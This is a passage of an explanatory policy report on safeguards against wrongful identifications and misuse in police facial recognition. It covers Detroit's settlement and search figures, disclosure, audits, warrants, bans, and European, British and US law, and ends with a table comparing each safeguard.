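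BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that the police ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, down 91 percent from 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead, compared with 60 percent of 115 requests in 2020, by the outlet's count. At the 2020 rate, the chance of nine searches producing at most one lead would be about one in 260, so either the examiners have become stricter or the photographs have become worse.

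The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* lists no searches that violated policy in 2025, up to 28 December. This is weak evidence of compliance because the police are reporting on themselves and made only nine searches. Even if the true violation rate were 25 percent, nine searches would include no violations about one time in 13. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can say how many wrongful arrests the rules prevented or how many violent offenders police failed to find.

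Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement, and the city cannot weaken protections that it added or changed after Williams sued in April 2021. Bans on live and mobile face recognition were already in the 2019 policy, so on a plain reading the agreement may not cover them. If so, the city's police board could allow live face recognition while the rules on lineups stayed in place.

### Disclosure, audits and compensation

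Disclosure to defendants comes later than disclosure to a judge, often when the defendant is already in jail, but it still gives a defence lawyer something to challenge. EPIC, a privacy group, describes a decision in which the New Jersey Supreme Court called access to details of the face search "necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial". The same records can also expose misuse if they show that police searched for someone's face without a legitimate reason.

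Disclosure can also affect cases built on language models. Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a drunk-driving suspect in November 2026 after learning that an AI tool had helped write the arrest report. But a judge can't tell from a general notice which sentences are wrong. If judges distrust every such report, police lose sound cases along with bad ones, and officers have a reason to hide their use of AI. A log of the model's draft and the officer's changes would be more useful than a general notice.

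Audits can find problems that no defendant knows about. Detroit agreed to review every face search since February 2017 that had led to an arrest or warrant by August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about cases without independent evidence. The police department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but did not immediately supply any findings. An audit can also catch officers looking up protesters or former girlfriends, but only if the rules forbid it. Auditors will record a permitted search as proper even if it harms the person found.

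Compensation makes a police force pay for its errors. Randal Quran Reid spent six days in jail on a Louisiana warrant after a sheriff's detective there relied on a false facial recognition match to a handbag thief. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports a $200,000 settlement. The sheriff's contract for the software, Clearview AI, had cost $25,000.

Damages for wrongful arrests are still a small expense when spread over every search. If the government paid $250,000 for each of the 15 known wrongful arrests, the total would be $3.75 million, or $37.50 per search over 100,000 searches. That is less than the $50 that an hour of an FBI agent's time cost in 2014. The real cost is lower, because some victims receive nothing and others never learn about the search. People the government identified correctly can rarely claim false arrest. They have to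 show instead that officials punished them for lawful conduct, as the two women suing over scans in Maine are trying to do.

### Limits on whom police may look for

An arrest warrant is supposed to ensure that police have the right person. To get a warrant for a face search, police must show a judge that they have good enough reason to identify the person in the photograph. Montana requires such a warrant for most police face searches, and *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) proposes requiring them more widely. These warrants do little to prevent errors, because the judge decides before the software has returned a name. But a judge should refuse to let police identify someone whose only conduct was holding a sign.

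Warrants also restore some of the labour that once limited surveillance. If each warrant took an hour, the 25,000 monthly searches of Britain's police database would need about 150 full-time staff, so police would have to decide which searches were worth the time. Police couldn't get a warrant for every face a live camera scans, though a court could approve each name on a watchlist.

Rulings on number plate cameras show that American courts disagree about how far this protection extends. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an Oklahoma deputy who followed a rental car only because it had California plates, and who checked its movements without a warrant. A federal judge suppressed the evidence and called the cameras "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated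 driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). That objection would apply equally if the cameras never misread a plate.

Two weeks earlier, Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (2026) had criticized courts for approving warrantless searches of the same kind. Right on Crime's *Guardrails for Growth* reports that another federal judge upheld a city's cameras but warned that the balance could change as cameras became more numerous and capable. Suppressing evidence also helps only people whom prosecutors charge, so it doesn't help a driver whose movements the police looked up out of curiosity and who was never charged.

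Limiting searches to serious crimes protects people from both harms. Under Detroit's current list of serious crimes, police could not have searched for the shoplifter they confused with Williams. The same list would have ruled out the searches that led to Osorio, Reid, Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson, which concerned a bad cheque, handbags, bank fraud and a stolen car. It would still have allowed the search in Woodruff's case. But police lose a way of finding thieves and fraudsters. The limit also depends on what counts as serious, and a government could evade it by describing protest as terrorism.

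Limits on watchlists and data sharing matter most when an agency's purpose changes, because the same cameras work with any list. Sharing data can also create errors. Texas's voter checks flagged citizens partly because the government was using Social Security records to check citizenship, which they were never designed for.

Deleting photographs reduces the number of people whom software can find, rightly or wrongly. If British police forces deleted a tenth of their custody photographs, a search for someone not in the database would return roughly a tenth fewer false candidates on average. Inspectors found that forces had kept pictures they should have deleted, so a deletion rule needs someone to enforce it.

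A ban stops both kinds of harm, but only for the agencies it covers. Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco are among the cities that have banned police use of facial recognition, according to Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU, quoted in Metro Times. Minneapolis's ban doesn't bind federal agents, who brought Mobile Fortify there and reportedly scanned protesters. A ban can also fall short because a department without the software could still receive a lead from the next town, which is how Fargo got Lipps's name.

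### The law in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has restricted live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing this use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The Act also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its gallery.

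Searches of stored photographs face looser rules. Police looking for a particular suspect need approval, which they must request within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, and that exception would probably cover a search like Kilmer's. But no decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone may rest on the software's result alone. These rules are among the Act's provisions on high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

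Britain has no statute written for police face recognition. Forces rely on general police powers, on data protection, equality and human rights law, and on their own policies. The High Court found these sufficient in the challenge to London's cameras. The Home Office consulted on a dedicated law between December 2025 and February 2026, asking who should authorize the more intrusive uses and whether one body should oversee them. Parliament could decide questions the judges did not, such as whether the police should have permanent cameras.

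At least 15 American states restrict or regulate police use of facial recognition, according to BridgeDetroit. Maine requires probable cause to believe that the unidentified person committed a serious crime. Maryland limits searches to listed crimes and, like Detroit, requires independent evidence before a match can support probable cause. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports.

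State laws on police generally can't control federal agents, so Mobile Fortify remains a matter for federal courts and Congress. Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over its immigration operations, including the face scans. Democrats introduced two bills early that year. One, from Bennie Thompson, would largely confine the app to official border crossings, so agents could still scan faces at airports but not on pavements. The other, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, would stop ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using face recognition at all.

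### The "high-impact" category

Under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A federal agency must test such a tool before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, ensure human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the tool, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

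When an agency places a tool outside the category, these duties don't apply to it. Privacy law still does, and the tool may still appear in the public inventory. But the memorandum doesn't require DHS to measure how often ELITE extracts the wrong address, or to give the people at that address a way to appeal.

The definition gives agencies a reason to say that their tools provide only leads. If a person formally makes the decision, officials can argue that the software isn't the principal basis for it, and they then don't have to test how often the software errs or whether staff overrule it. On paper, Kilmer's department also treated matches as leads. A better test would measure how often officers act on a result without other evidence, which an agency could do by sampling its own files.

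Even the high-impact label doesn't ensure that an agency assesses a tool before using it. DHS's January 2026 inventory labeled Mobile Fortify high-impact but listed ICE's impact assessment as still in progress, months after agents had begun scanning people. Because the memorandum instructs agencies but isn't a statute, someone the app misidentifies ordinarily can't sue over a missing assessment.

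### Regulation or prohibition

Improving accuracy can make it easier to expand surveillance, as happened with the police in South Wales. Campaigners who demand better software may help remove the objection most people find persuasive. But refusing to fix errors would be worse for people like Osorio, who would keep being arrested while the campaign for a ban continued. A city can avoid some of this conflict by adopting limits on use before it buys the better software, because a police force that already relies on a tool will defend it.

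Supporters of regulated use can argue that a ban would harm some crime victims, since face search has helped police find attackers. A complete ban would also prevent the kind of search that has cleared innocent people. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn faced trial for killing a friend in a car crash until his lawyer used Clearview to identify a passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat, The New York Times reported in 2022.

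Michigan's state police say a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, which would be slower and more expensive. Miami's police restrict who can search and treat a match as a tip that detectives must follow up, according to Assistant Chief Aguilar (2024) in *Questions for the Record*. Cochran (2025), writing for a conservative criminal justice group in *Emerging Technologies in Law Enforcement*, judges that the benefits of police AI seem to outweigh the harms if it comes with transparency and oversight. Detroit's settlement is better evidence than Aguilar's account or Cochran's judgment because it shows that enforceable rules can change how often police use the software.

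Supporters of prohibition can answer that police in Florence, Reno and Cleveland had been told a match was only a lead. Detroit's stronger rules came only after an arrest and three years of litigation, and a court will enforce them for four years. Wessler concludes that the technology is "fundamentally dangerous in the hands of law enforcement". A ban is also easier to enforce, because outsiders need only discover that a search happened, not work out whether a detective had enough other evidence. Police could use a camera network built for finding rapists to find protesters just by changing the list. A later government could repeal a ban too, but it would have to buy and install the system before using it, which takes time and attracts notice.

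These arguments don't apply equally to every tool. When police search stored photographs for a murder suspect, they usually have time to find other evidence, and a court can review what they did. An immigration agent scanning a face with a phone doesn't have that time and usually doesn't answer to a judge, and a correct result can be as damaging as a false one. The case for a ban is much stronger there. Detroit already makes roughly this distinction by allowing searches of still images for violent crimes and forbidding mobile and live scans.

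| Safeguard | Wrong identifications | Misuse of correct identifications | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm | Far fewer per search | No protection; may encourage wider use | Strong laboratory tests |
| Higher threshold | Fewer, but more misses | Almost no protection | Strong tests; British police reversed it |
| Displayed score | Fewer if officers understand it | No protection | One experiment; Dillon's case shows the risk |
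| Independent corroboration | Far fewer if someone enforces it | No protection | Many wrongful arrests where police skipped it |
| Disclosure to judges and defendants | Fewer arrests; helps correct errors | Can expose improper searches | Court cases, no overall figures |
| Audits | Can find hidden errors | Can find forbidden searches | Detroit supplied no findings |
| Compensation | Weak deterrent | Harder to obtain | A few settlements |
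| Warrant for the search | Little effect on each result | Strong protection if judges are strict | Divided plate camera rulings |
| Serious crimes only | Fewer, because police search less | Strong, unless the list grows | Known cases; Detroit's fall in searches |
| Limits on watchlists and sharing | Somewhat fewer | Strong while the limits last | London's cameras; Texas voter checks |
| Deletion | Somewhat fewer | Protects people no longer on file | Arithmetic; British inspections |
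| Ban | None by the agencies it covers | None by the agencies it covers | City bans don't stop federal agents |
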